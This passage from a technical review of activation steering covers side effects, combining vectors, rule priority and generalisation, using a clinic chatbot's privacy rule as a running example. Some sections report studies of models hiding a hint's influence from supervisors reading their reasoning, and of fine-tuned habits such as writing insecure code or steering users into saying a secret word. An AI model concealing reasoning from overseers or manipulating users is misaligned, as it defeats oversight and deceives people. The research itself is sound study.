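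In Raj's results, spillover between behaviours was largest about 42 per cent of the way up the models, where it averaged 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths. In three of his four models, his procedure also picked the layer at that depth most often as the best place to steer. Choosing a layer only for its effect on the target behaviour may therefore mean choosing the one that disturbs other behaviours the most.

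The other main explanation is that steering pushes activations outside their normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's activations lie near a limited region of activation space, which its later layers have learned to process. The further a strong vector moves an activation from that region, the less reliably the later layers process it. The damage should therefore grow with the vector's strength, whatever the vector represents. In Raj's experiments, the loss in predicting ordinary text rose with the length of the vector relative to the activation (rank correlation 0.82). The rise in hallucination when steering in either direction also fits this explanation.

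The damage must depend on how far steering moves activations, since Mishra and colleagues' theorem applies even to tiny pushes, which do little harm. Steering can also do damage without lengthening activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods that both preserve an activation's length, and at high strengths one of them damaged the text far more than the other. In SteerScope, a method that rotates activations without lengthening them reduced English fluency by 0.23 points on the smaller model, for a concept gain of only 0.08.

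The two explanations can both be right for pushes of different strengths. Entanglement better explains the shifts in politics and flattery that remained after Siu and colleagues filtered out strong pushes. Leaving the normal range better explains repetition, incoherence and replies that never end. Running the capability tests with random vectors of the same length as the real ones would help to separate the two explanations. If random vectors did just as much damage, entanglement with the target could not be the reason. Raj had suitable random vectors but measured only their effect on the target behaviours.

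Excessive steering strength is sometimes offered as a separate explanation for these side effects, and it may account for most of Sprejer and colleagues' results. It is the most hopeful explanation, because a vector's strength is easy to reduce. But in Raj's study, more than half of the combinations had no useful strength that kept the loss within 1 point.

### Ways to reduce the damage

The improvements that Yang and colleagues saw at low strength show that steering doesn't always reduce capability. But they are a poor basis for a plan, because they appeared for only some vectors and the target effect is also small at those strengths. A slightly higher MMLU score wouldn't make up for a clinic's chatbot failing to follow a rule.

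Training the vector helps more. In SteerScope, methods that adjust a vector by training it on replies generally had better trade-off curves than methods that compute one from averages. This is probably because training scores whole replies and so penalises a vector that damages the text, whereas computing a vector from averages includes no test of how adding it affects the output. The trained methods still fell short of prompting, and RePS lost a lot of relevance and fluency in languages other than English, for which it had no training examples.

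The third reply is to steer less often. Siu and colleagues added a gate like CAST's, which applies the vector only when the prompt resembles the intended cases. When they steered against refusal, the gate kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and reduced the unintended changes to about the level of the filtered version. The gate worked badly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so it applied the vector when it shouldn't have. Even where the gate worked well, some unintended changes remained.

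Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gate each token separately. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Their methods measure how far an activation extends along the steering direction, a number ρ, and leave it alone if ρ is above a boundary m. Below the boundary, one method moves every activation to the same target value. The other reflects it across the boundary:

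h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to a length of 1. With m = 5 and α = 1, an activation at 2 moves to 8, while one at 4.9 moves only to 5.1. The other method, with a target value of 9, moves both to 9.

All the methods restored much of the honesty and compassion. Adding a fixed vector to every token lowered the models' scores on three tests of general ability and made them repeat themselves more over conversations of five to ten turns. The reflecting method preserved ability best. The target-value method was nearly as good, except when steering the Llama model towards honesty. In that case, activations from ordinary requests lay near or below the boundary, and the target-value method pushed them all the way to the target. Reflection would barely move the ones just below the boundary.

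This is good evidence that a gate can protect conversations unrelated to the target. But the clinic's gate would open when somebody's medical information comes up, so it would not protect the conversations in which a wrong dose or a muddled sentence does the most harm. The clinic would have to run its capability tests on medical conversations with the vector switched on, including ones in which the patient has consented and the chatbot should read out the record accurately.

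## Using many directions at once

A clinic would have many rules besides the one about medical information. Its chatbot might also have to answer in the caller's language, keep replies short, never suggest a dose, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The obvious way to convert such a list is to make a vector vᵢ for each rule, choose a strength αᵢ for it, and add everything up:

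h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

### How the vectors interfere

Suppose every vector has a length of 1, so that the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Along one rule's direction, the activation then gets that rule's own push plus a contribution from every other rule:

push along vᵢ = αᵢ + the sum, over all other rules j, of αⱼ × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

If two vectors have a cosine of −0.45 with each other and a developer adds both at strength 1, the push along each is only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of what was intended. The developer can correct this by multiplying both strengths by about 1.8.

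Fifty vectors with random directions can interfere with each other less than two vectors with similar directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The contributions of the other 49 vectors along any one direction therefore mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √49/64, or 0.11. An intended push of 1 usually comes out between 0.9 and 1.1.

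If the fifty vectors instead have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, their contributions no longer cancel. The other 49 vectors add an average of 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 to the push along each one, so an intended push of 1 becomes 5.9. Dividing all the strengths by 5.9 would bring the push back to 1, but it wouldn't change the sum's direction. If every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.1, the part common to all the vectors makes up only a tenth of each one's squared length but 85 per cent of the sum's, so the combined push is mostly towards whatever the fifty rules share.

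Related rules probably behave like this second case. Much of what the rules' vectors share may be the fact that there is a rule to follow, as with Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors. A clinic's rules would also tend to share a medical setting and a cautious tone.

### Correcting for the overlap

The developer can measure the cosines and choose strengths that correct for them. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) put the cosines in a table G, called the Gram matrix. If w lists the pushes the developer wants, using w as the strengths produces pushes of Gw, but using G⁻¹w produces exactly w.

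For example, suppose two vectors have a cosine of 0.7 and the developer wants a push of 1 along the first and none along the second. Adding the first vector alone also gives a push of 0.7 along the second. With the corrected strengths of 1.96 and −1.37, the push along the first is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and the push along the second is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0.

The correction makes the combined vector 1.4 times as long as the original, and longer vectors generally do more damage. The length needed rises steeply as rules become more alike. If the vectors for the medical rule and an absolute ban on disclosure had a cosine of 0.98, pushing by 1 towards the rule and not at all towards the ban would take a vector five times as long as the original.

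Pan and colleagues tested the correction on questions about climate policy. Their four directions stood for emphasis on factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future generations. Judge models compared each steered reply from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with an unsteered reply to the same question and chose the one that emphasized a given value more.

| Strengths | Steered reply chosen, target value | Steered reply chosen, other values | Difference |
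|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference, mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values. Even the corrected vectors barely strengthened their targets, though, since 50 per cent would mean no effect. The uncorrected vectors caused no visible spillover on average, although similar vectors in a larger Llama had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. Overlapping directions evidently don't necessarily produce overlapping effects in the text, which fits Raj's finding that cosines only weakly predict how steering one behaviour affects another. These scores come from requests for one value at a time, so they don't show that four values can all be strengthened at once.

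The condition number summarises how entangled a set of directions is. For two vectors with a positive cosine c, it is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 1 for vectors at right angles, 5.7 for a cosine of 0.7 and 99 for a cosine of 0.98. A high value means small errors in the vectors can cause large errors in the corrected push. Fifty random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a condition number of about 1.6. Pan and colleagues' four real directions had a condition number of 24.4, and a set of 12 had 329.7.

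Another approach is to remove from each vector the part that lies along the others. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this helps but doesn't eliminate interference. With warmth and sycophancy, part of the trouble was that hardly any of the examples were warm without also being sycophantic, even after the researchers had separated the two directions. A clinic could have the same problem if its examples of careful replies were all refusals, and adjusting the vectors wouldn't fix it.

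### One vector per layer

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that summing vectors for several behaviours into one was largely unsuccessful, and they suggested adding each vector at a different layer. In a small test on one model, Stolfo and colleagues had some success adding vectors for two instructions at different layers.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues tested this idea more thoroughly in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), using two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made difference-of-means vectors for answering in one of nine non-English languages, for being concise, and for a third attribute related to refusal. They found a good layer and strength for each vector separately. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

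Each combination's score was the harmonic mean of its success on each attribute and the relevance of the reply. For language with conciseness, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for both, and the results varied widely between languages. When asked how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama answered in one short line of ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain. The paper lists this reply as a success, although it left out herd immunity. Very short replies like this get high conciseness scores, since a reply half as long as the original gets 0.5 and one a tenth as long gets 0.9.

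Combining the vectors for language and the refusal-related attribute did better than prompting on average in all four models, and so did combining all three attributes. Prompting was a weak baseline in the three-way test because the models often refused the written request. Two of the vectors in that test also shared a layer, which broke the rule of one vector per layer.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles, as most of these were. The vectors for language and conciseness, which combined less successfully, had slightly positive cosines in later layers. In the larger Qwen model, adding the refusal-related vector made language steering worse only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors overlapped with it most in late layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The overlap appeared in later layers than the ones where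 they added the vectors, so it is not obvious how it would cause the interference.

Using separate layers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, the resulting difference between the target value and the others was only 1.5 points, the smallest of any method in their main table.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined up to four vectors for writing preferences that were meant to be compatible, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. They tried applying the vectors at separate layers, making them orthogonal to each other, and averaging them in two ways, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Under every method, adding vectors weakened the expression of the preferences. With four vectors, most methods either failed to produce the preferences or scored below zero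 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Averaging four vectors of equal length at right angles leaves each with a quarter of its strength. Adding them keeps each at full strength, but the sum is twice as long as any one vector, which makes incoherent text more likely. Subbiah and colleagues had to retune the balance between expression and coherence for each setting.

### Rotating the activation instead

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces addition with a rotation, which changes an activation's direction but not its length. The paper reports the angles between vectors for five conversational tones in one layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" were about 117 degrees apart (cosine −0.45), so they partly cancel when added. Those for "casual" and "empathetic" were about 63 degrees apart (cosine 0.46), so they reinforce each other.

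ORBIT first builds one shared subspace, a small part of the activation space that contains the directions for all the chosen traits. Each trait contributes its difference of means, b, scaled to a length of 1, and the main direction in which its examples still vary. At each token, the method then works out how far the activation h points away from each trait:

gₖ = max(0, −h·bₖ)

The method multiplies each trait direction by its g and adds the results to get a target direction. It then rotates the part of h inside the subspace to point in that direction and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

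Suppose there are two traits with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), ignoring the directions of remaining variation. The activation (−3, −4, 2) points away from both, so g is 3 for the first trait and 4 for the second. The method rotates the part inside the subspace, (−3, −4), to (3, 4), keeping its length of 5, so the activation becomes (3, 4, 2). The activation (3, −4, 2) already expresses the first trait, so only the second needs correcting. The published pseudocode turns it into (0, 5, 2), which no longer expresses the first trait. The paper also mentions rotating only within the second trait's own part of the space, which would leave the first coordinate at 3.

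ORBIT's single shared rotation matters because when Ghasemi and colleagues applied a separate rotation for each trait, one after another, the result depended on the order. For empathy and sycophancy, none of the separate rotations noticeably raised sycophancy, while ORBIT raised both traits.

In the main tests, they steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters towards one, two or three traits at once. They also tried four and five tones on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A judge model scored how strongly the replies expressed the chosen tones, from 0 to 10:

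| Tones at once | Unsteered | Sum of vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 6.14 |
| 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |
| 4 | Not reported | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| 5 | Not reported | 4.58 | 4.90 |

ORBIT's gain over the unsteered model shrinks from 2.28 points with one tone to 0.49 with three. The unsteered scores rise even though each tone appears equally often in the first three rows, so the judge seems to give higher scores when it rates several tones together. This makes the last two rows hard to interpret, because if the unsteered model would still score above 5 there, steering with five tones has no benefit.

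ORBIT did better on a second set of traits, which included humour, empathy and sycophancy. In the same model, it raised the average score for three traits from 1.86 to 3.83, while summing vectors reached 2.21. But a measure that rewards balanced improvement fell from 2.52 with one trait to 1.22 with three. Averages can also hide declines in individual traits. With three tones in the smallest Llama, the tone that did worst lost about a point on average under both ORBIT and plain addition.

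Training can make vectors work together in other ways. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses a trained classifier to find the change that moves an activation towards several attributes at once. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) learns a vector for each attribute and one function that applies them all. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* trains the gates for a combination together, because each gate receives an activation that the other vectors have already changed. A clinic that trained its gates together might have to retrain them whenever it added a rule.

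### A theoretical limit

The 12 directions in Pan and colleagues' extended set seem to be the most that anyone has tested together for steering text. The next most in these experiments is ORBIT's five. A clinic might have forty rules, so a theory of when combining directions stops working would be useful.

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a theory of how interference builds up when many directions are added at once. It assumes that a model has m features with random directions in n dimensions, where m is larger than n. Adding k of these directions also slightly pushes the features that should stay inactive. Some of these pushes are positive and some are negative, so they would normally average out. But Zhou also assumes that the activations pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pushes of 1 and −1 then become 1 and 0, which average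 0.5 instead of 0, so the interference accumulates.

With γ = k/n and δ = m/n, Zhou puts the limit where:

√γ + √(2(δ − γ) · log(1/Δ)) = 1

Here 1/Δ is roughly e(δ − γ)/√(2π). The first term grows with the number of directions in use, and the second with the number of features that must stay inactive. Zhou argues that beyond the limit, no combination can activate the chosen features without activating others.

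A clinic can't use this formula to work out how many rules it can add. Zhou's own experiment had 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, so δ was 8. The second term is then above 5 for every γ between 0 and 1, and the equation has no solution. Taken literally, the formula would rule out using even a single direction, but single directions often work.

The experiment used one layer of Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. Zhou found about 500 sparse autoencoder features for properties such as "red" and "cylinder", using computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Zhou then added random groups of these features together and measured the interference, or how much of the sum reached other features. Interference rose sharply with somewhat fewer features than the theory predicted for random directions, which Zhou attributes to correlations between related features.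 This result agrees with the arithmetic for fifty overlapping vectors. However, Zhou measured only interference inside the model, not the quality of the model's writing.

### Long lists of written rules

Prompting also gets worse as rules accumulate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints at a time. A program could check each constraint, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden word or a limit on word length. Reliable compliance broke down beyond five or six constraints. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, satisfied every constraint in fewer than half of the prompts once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

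The main reason is that small failure rates compound. If a chatbot follows each of forty rules 99 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all forty only 67 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per rule, that falls to 13 per cent. Vasileva found that failing one constraint made a model only slightly more likely to fail another, unless both depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. The models also became less reliable on each constraint as the list grew. On average, they met about 71 per cent of constraints given alone and 41 per cent of those given in groups of eight.

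Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and they could handle one or two more constraints at most when allowed to correct their replies or try five times. This limit isn't fixed, though, since newer models did much better. GPT-5.2 reached its halfway point at two constraints and GPT-5.5 at seven.

A prompted model may find a clinic's rules easier to follow than the constraints in Vasileva's tests, which all applied to every reply. Most of the clinic's rules would be irrelevant to any one conversation. If a caller asks about opening hours, a prompted model can ignore the rules about doses, chest pain and medical information. A plain sum of vectors still applies all forty in that conversation, unless each vector has its own gate.

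None of these studies tested both steering and prompting on the same long list of rules. Kang and colleagues compared the two methods on two and three attributes, and which method worked better depended on the attributes.

### Priority between rules

Rules sometimes conflict even when their vectors don't interfere by accident. Suppose the clinic adds a second rule, "Tell an ambulance crew what they need to know to treat a patient," and wants it to override the medical rule in an emergency. Suppose the privacy vector changes the chatbot's inclination to disclose by −3 and the emergency vector changes it by +2.

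The total is −1 in every conversation, whether the chatbot is talking to a paramedic or a nosy neighbour. Strengths of 30 and 29 would also give −1, so the sum doesn't show which rule should take priority. As with any single fixed vector, the chatbot can treat these two people differently only if the unsteered model was already more inclined to tell the paramedic.

This kind of compromise is sometimes the aim. Pan and colleagues want a developer to be able to ask for 70 per cent emphasis on one value and 30 per cent on another, and a weighted sum suits that well. People also weigh principles against each other, as the annotators in Buyl and colleagues' study did. But "the emergency rule overrides the privacy rule" means that the emergency rule applies whenever the two conflict, not just that it gets more weight.

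Even with gates, the strengths would add up, so several minor rules could outweigh an important one. If the privacy rule pushes by −3 and three minor rules about being helpful each push by +1.5, the net push is +1.5, in favor of the minor rules. For every rule to outrank all those below it combined, each strength would have to exceed the sum of the lower ones, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8. With this doubling, the tenth rule would need a strength of 512, and the fortieth about 550 billion.

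ORBIT's gates don't weight rules by priority either. They give the most weight to whichever trait the current activation opposes most, so a style rule that the activation strongly opposes could outweigh a privacy rule that it opposes only slightly.

A developer could instead use explicit logic, like GAVEL's Boolean rules, to switch off the privacy vector whenever the emergency rule applies. This would give the rules a true order of priority, but that order would be in the program that controls the vectors, not in the vectors themselves.

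The clinic can write in a prompt which rule comes first. If it doesn't, the model will favour one anyway. Vasileva included 444 prompts with constraints that no reply could satisfy together, and all 15 models made the same kinds of choices. When a prompt required certain words and banned a letter they contained, the models included the words 73 per cent of the time and never avoided the letter. But when a prompt banned digits and required numbers that added up to a given total, they followed the ban 91 per cent of the time and never met the requirement. The prompts gave no order of priority, so these results don't show how well the models would have followed one.

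## Whether steering applies the rule to new cases

A clinic expects its written rule to cover conversations that nobody has anticipated. A steering vector comes from a limited set of examples, so the clinic needs to know how far the vector's effect extends beyond them. Researchers usually test a vector on held-out cases, but these can differ from the training examples in several ways, and success with one kind of difference is weak evidence of success with the others.

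### Four kinds of new case

Suppose the clinic built its vector from conversations in which strangers ask outright for a patient's cancer diagnosis.

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Did Anna's scan turn anything up?" | The effect doesn't depend on particular phrases |
| Subject matter | A caller asks about Anna's fertility treatment | The effect covers medical information in general |
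| Exceptions and edge cases | The brother named on Anna's form asks for her results, and a week later she withdraws her consent | The steered model takes account of consent, and of whose it is |
| Form of task | A receptionist asks the chatbot to turn Anna's notes into an email to her employer | The rule governs whatever the model does, not just its answers to questions |

A chatbot that steering had made withhold information in general would pass three of these tests, because withholding is the right response to the new wording, the new illness and the new task. Each of these tests therefore needs matching cases in which the rule doesn't require withholding anything, such as a question about insulin in unfamiliar words or an email about parking at the clinic. In those cases, the steered model should write what the unsteered model would have written.

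Most of the evidence concerns new wording and, to a lesser extent, new subject matter. Steering vectors often keep their effect in other languages, but effects measured with multiple-choice questions often shrink or disappear when the model writes free text.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions, and tested them on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. They looked at each question separately, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages.

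For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer, repeating this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these differences. If the differences are −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 2. If they are 1, 0.5 and 0, the steerability is −0.5, so steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely.

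Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several it was negative for nearly half of the questions. Even then, a vector can have a positive average effect. In a clinic, this would mean that the privacy vector protects most patients a little better but exposes some patients more.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. The vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, and which letter or word worked better differed between datasets. The researchers had balanced the training questions so that A and B, or Yes and No, represented the behaviour equally often, but this did not prevent the bias. The bias explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

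Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts mostly worked well with the new ones, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average. This suggests that steering carries over fairly well to new wording, but the questions came from the same datasets, so the result doesn't test new subject matter. The vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. That tendency was weak, but it is a problem for anyone who wants steering to produce behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise show.

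### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether better training prompts would help. They used 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Their seven types of prompt used different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

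All seven prompt types had a positive average effect and none was clearly the best, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. In Braun's thesis, which extends this work, it ranged only from 29 to 43 per cent across the seven prompt types, so the choice of behaviour mattered far more than the choice of prompt.

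The individual training differences agreed more closely in the reliable datasets. If two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. Most of each difference has cancelled out, and the vector moves both activations in a direction that suits neither. In the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as the final vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

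This creates a problem for any rule with an exception. Suppose the clinic builds its vector by subtracting replies that break the rule from replies that follow it. When a stranger asks, the difference is withholding minus disclosing. When the brother named on the form asks, the clinic wants him to have the results, so the difference is disclosing minus withholding. With equal numbers of each case, the two differences largely cancel. The remainder might be what the two correct replies have in common, which is what the clinic wants, but it would be short and noisy. Leaving out the conversations with consent would produce differences that agree closely and a strong vector for withholding, so choosing the training set for high agreement would mean dropping the exception.

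Agreement may also be high simply because the prompts share similar text. When Braun put an instruction in the training prompts and recorded the activation before any answer, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set, with a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets, while the standard prompts needed about 150 pairs. Yet the vectors made with instructions were no more reliable. Adding similar text to every prompt probably shifts every activation in a similar way, whether or not that shift controls the behaviour. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a vector controls the behaviour when the vector was made by running the model with and without a written rule.

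Different vectors for the same behaviour also failed on different questions. Between many prompt types, success was strongly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8. Success on individual questions was not strongly correlated, and some of those correlations were negative. A clinic that rebuilt its vector after finding a failure might fix that conversation but cause failures in others.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for predictors in six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

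SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance with the property + variance without it)

Here v is the difference of means, and each variance is the average squared distance of a group's activations from their own mean. The earlier vector (3, −1, 0) has a squared length of 10, and the activations for the withholding and disclosing replies each have a variance of 2, so the ratio is 10/(2 + 2) = 2.5. The ratio rises when the two means are further apart or the activations within each group are closer together.

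Across 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. The correlation was still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. To find out why, the researchers made artificial activations containing a known direction plus interference from other directions. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91), and was largely unrelated to how many other directions were active. A low ratio in a real model may therefore indicate that the vector doesn't match the intended direction well.

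This test takes little extra computation, since it needs only the activations already collected to make the vector. But the training and test questions came from the same datasets and were all multiple choice, so a high ratio predicts only that a vector will work on more questions of that kind, not what will happen in a case like the one where Anna's brother asks.

### Teaching a model to mention hints

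Some vectors work well outside the setting they came from. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. Developers hope to supervise models by reading this reasoning, but a model may follow a hint in its prompt without mentioning it. The desired behavior resembles the conditional rule "If a hint influenced your answer, say so."

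The researchers added one of four hints to test questions, each pointing to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue about how the answer would be graded, or an improper insider tip. They steered three models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion. They made the steering vectors in four ways: from the models' own replies that did and did not mention the hint, from templates, by training on text that mentioned the specific hint, and by training on one general sentence about considering the hints in the problem.

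Only the larger Gemma model changed reliably. With the professor's opinion as the hint, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned it by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, and 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four kinds of vector did about equally well, with gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. Even in this model, steering changed replies in both directions. The 6-point gain on GPQA was the net result of 22 per cent of replies starting to mention the professor and 16 per cent stopping.

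Where steering worked, a vector built for one hint worked about as well on another hint as that hint's own vector did, and the same was true across the three sets of questions. The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with how steerable the new setting was (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets), but only weakly with how steerable the original setting was (0.11 and 0.22). The strong correlations were partly due to using the same test questions for both measurements. Splitting the questions in half to remove this overlap lowered those correlations to 0.41 and 0.75, although the smaller samples would have lowered them anyway.

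This is real transfer to new subject matter, but the vector may carry something simpler than the rule. The researchers checked whether steering just made the models follow hints more, and found that it didn't. Their figures for the larger Gemma model on MMLU also allow another check, which is whether steering affected replies that followed the hint more than replies that didn't. The last row follows from the other three:

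| Share of replies | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted answer | 32% | 35% |
| Mentioned the hint | 62% | 89% |
| Mentioned it, among those that chose the hinted answer | 69% | 95% |
| Mentioned it, among those that chose another answer | about 59% | about 86% |

The gains in the last two rows are almost identical. Steering cut hidden use of the hint from 31 to 5 per cent, as a supervisor would want, but it did this by making the model mention the hint more often in general. That does little harm here, because saying "the professor prefers B, but I disagree" has no drawback, and a hint can influence a model that ends up rejecting it. The same pattern in a privacy vector would be a failure, because the medical rule requires different behaviour when its condition doesn't hold.

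Nguyen and colleagues note that one unvalidated judge model supplied all the labels. They also note that they chose a separate layer for each setting, so the choice of layer may partly explain the differences between settings.

### Moral scenarios with one detail changed

A better test of exceptions changes one relevant fact and keeps the rest of the case the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with dilemmas based on rules such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break the law". In one, the only way to free a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims people close to the decision-maker. Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

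They then tried to control this sensitivity in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for altered and original scenarios, with more weight on scenarios where the alteration had made the model more likely to break the rule. On 32 held-out scenarios, steering with a negative strength cancelled the effect of the alteration, and steering with a positive strength increased it. For the version that spelled out benefits, the fitted effect fell from about +9 points without steering to about −2 at a strength of −5. They computed the vectors from questions with answers labelled A and B, and also tested them on two other question formats. Steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points.

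Those are good results for new scenarios. But an appendix gives the effect of the same vectors on the original scenarios, where there was no special context to be sensitive to. The figures are the average change in the probability of breaking the rule, in percentage points, for each unit of strength:

| Context the vector came from | Altered scenarios | Original scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 2.2 | 2.5 |
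| Vivid suffering | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Victims are close | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The vectors pushed the model towards breaking the rule about equally in the original and altered scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer treat the second column as a control showing that a vector can imitate the effect of a context, but it also undercuts their claim to have steered sensitivity. They measured sensitivity as the steered answer to the altered scenario minus the *unsteered* answer to the original. A deployed model would be steered on both, so the difference between its answers would hardly change. The legal assistant in their example, which needs less sensitivity to context, would instead become stricter about everything.

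Suppose a clinic made a vector from conversations with and without a consent form, and found that subtracting it stopped the chatbot from sharing records. To check whether steering applied the consent rule, the clinic would have to steer both sets of conversations. If sharing changed by the same amount in both, the clinic would have found a direction for sharing records, and the chatbot would be no better at noticing consent.

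### Constant vectors that reproduce fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that a vector can encode something more general than its examples comes from research on out-of-context reasoning. In this kind of reasoning, a model learns something that its training examples only imply, then uses it to answer questions of a different kind. For example, researchers can fine-tune a model to choose the riskier of two options in many invented situations, without labelling either option as risky. When they then ask the model about itself, its answers describe a preference for risk.

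In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changed inside a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Besides a task about risky and safe choices, they used two harder ones. In one, the model was given distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then had to identify City 12345 and answer questions about it. In the other, it was given inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, under a meaningless name, then had to describe the function in words and in code.

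They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Training these matrices at a single layer worked at least as well as training them at every layer. They then recorded what the matrices contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 contributions lay along the same line, with cosines close to 1 or −1, so fine-tuning had in effect found a steering vector.

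The researchers tested this by training a single vector from scratch on the same examples, without fine-tuning the model. On the choice, city and function tasks, the vectors matched or outperformed the fine-tuned models. A vector trained on examples that contained only numbers let the model explain a function in English, which is generalisation to a new form of task. None of the difference-of-means vectors described above achieved this.

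Two details limit the comparison with a written rule. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so they had already decided where it applied. Success also depended on the layer, and for Tokyo the vector worked only in layers 14 to 16.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the result to larger models and to two other habits: writing insecure code, and steering a conversation so that the user says a secret word. The figures show how often each model correctly described its habit:

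| Habit | Fine-tuned model | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 61% |

### The concept the vector activates

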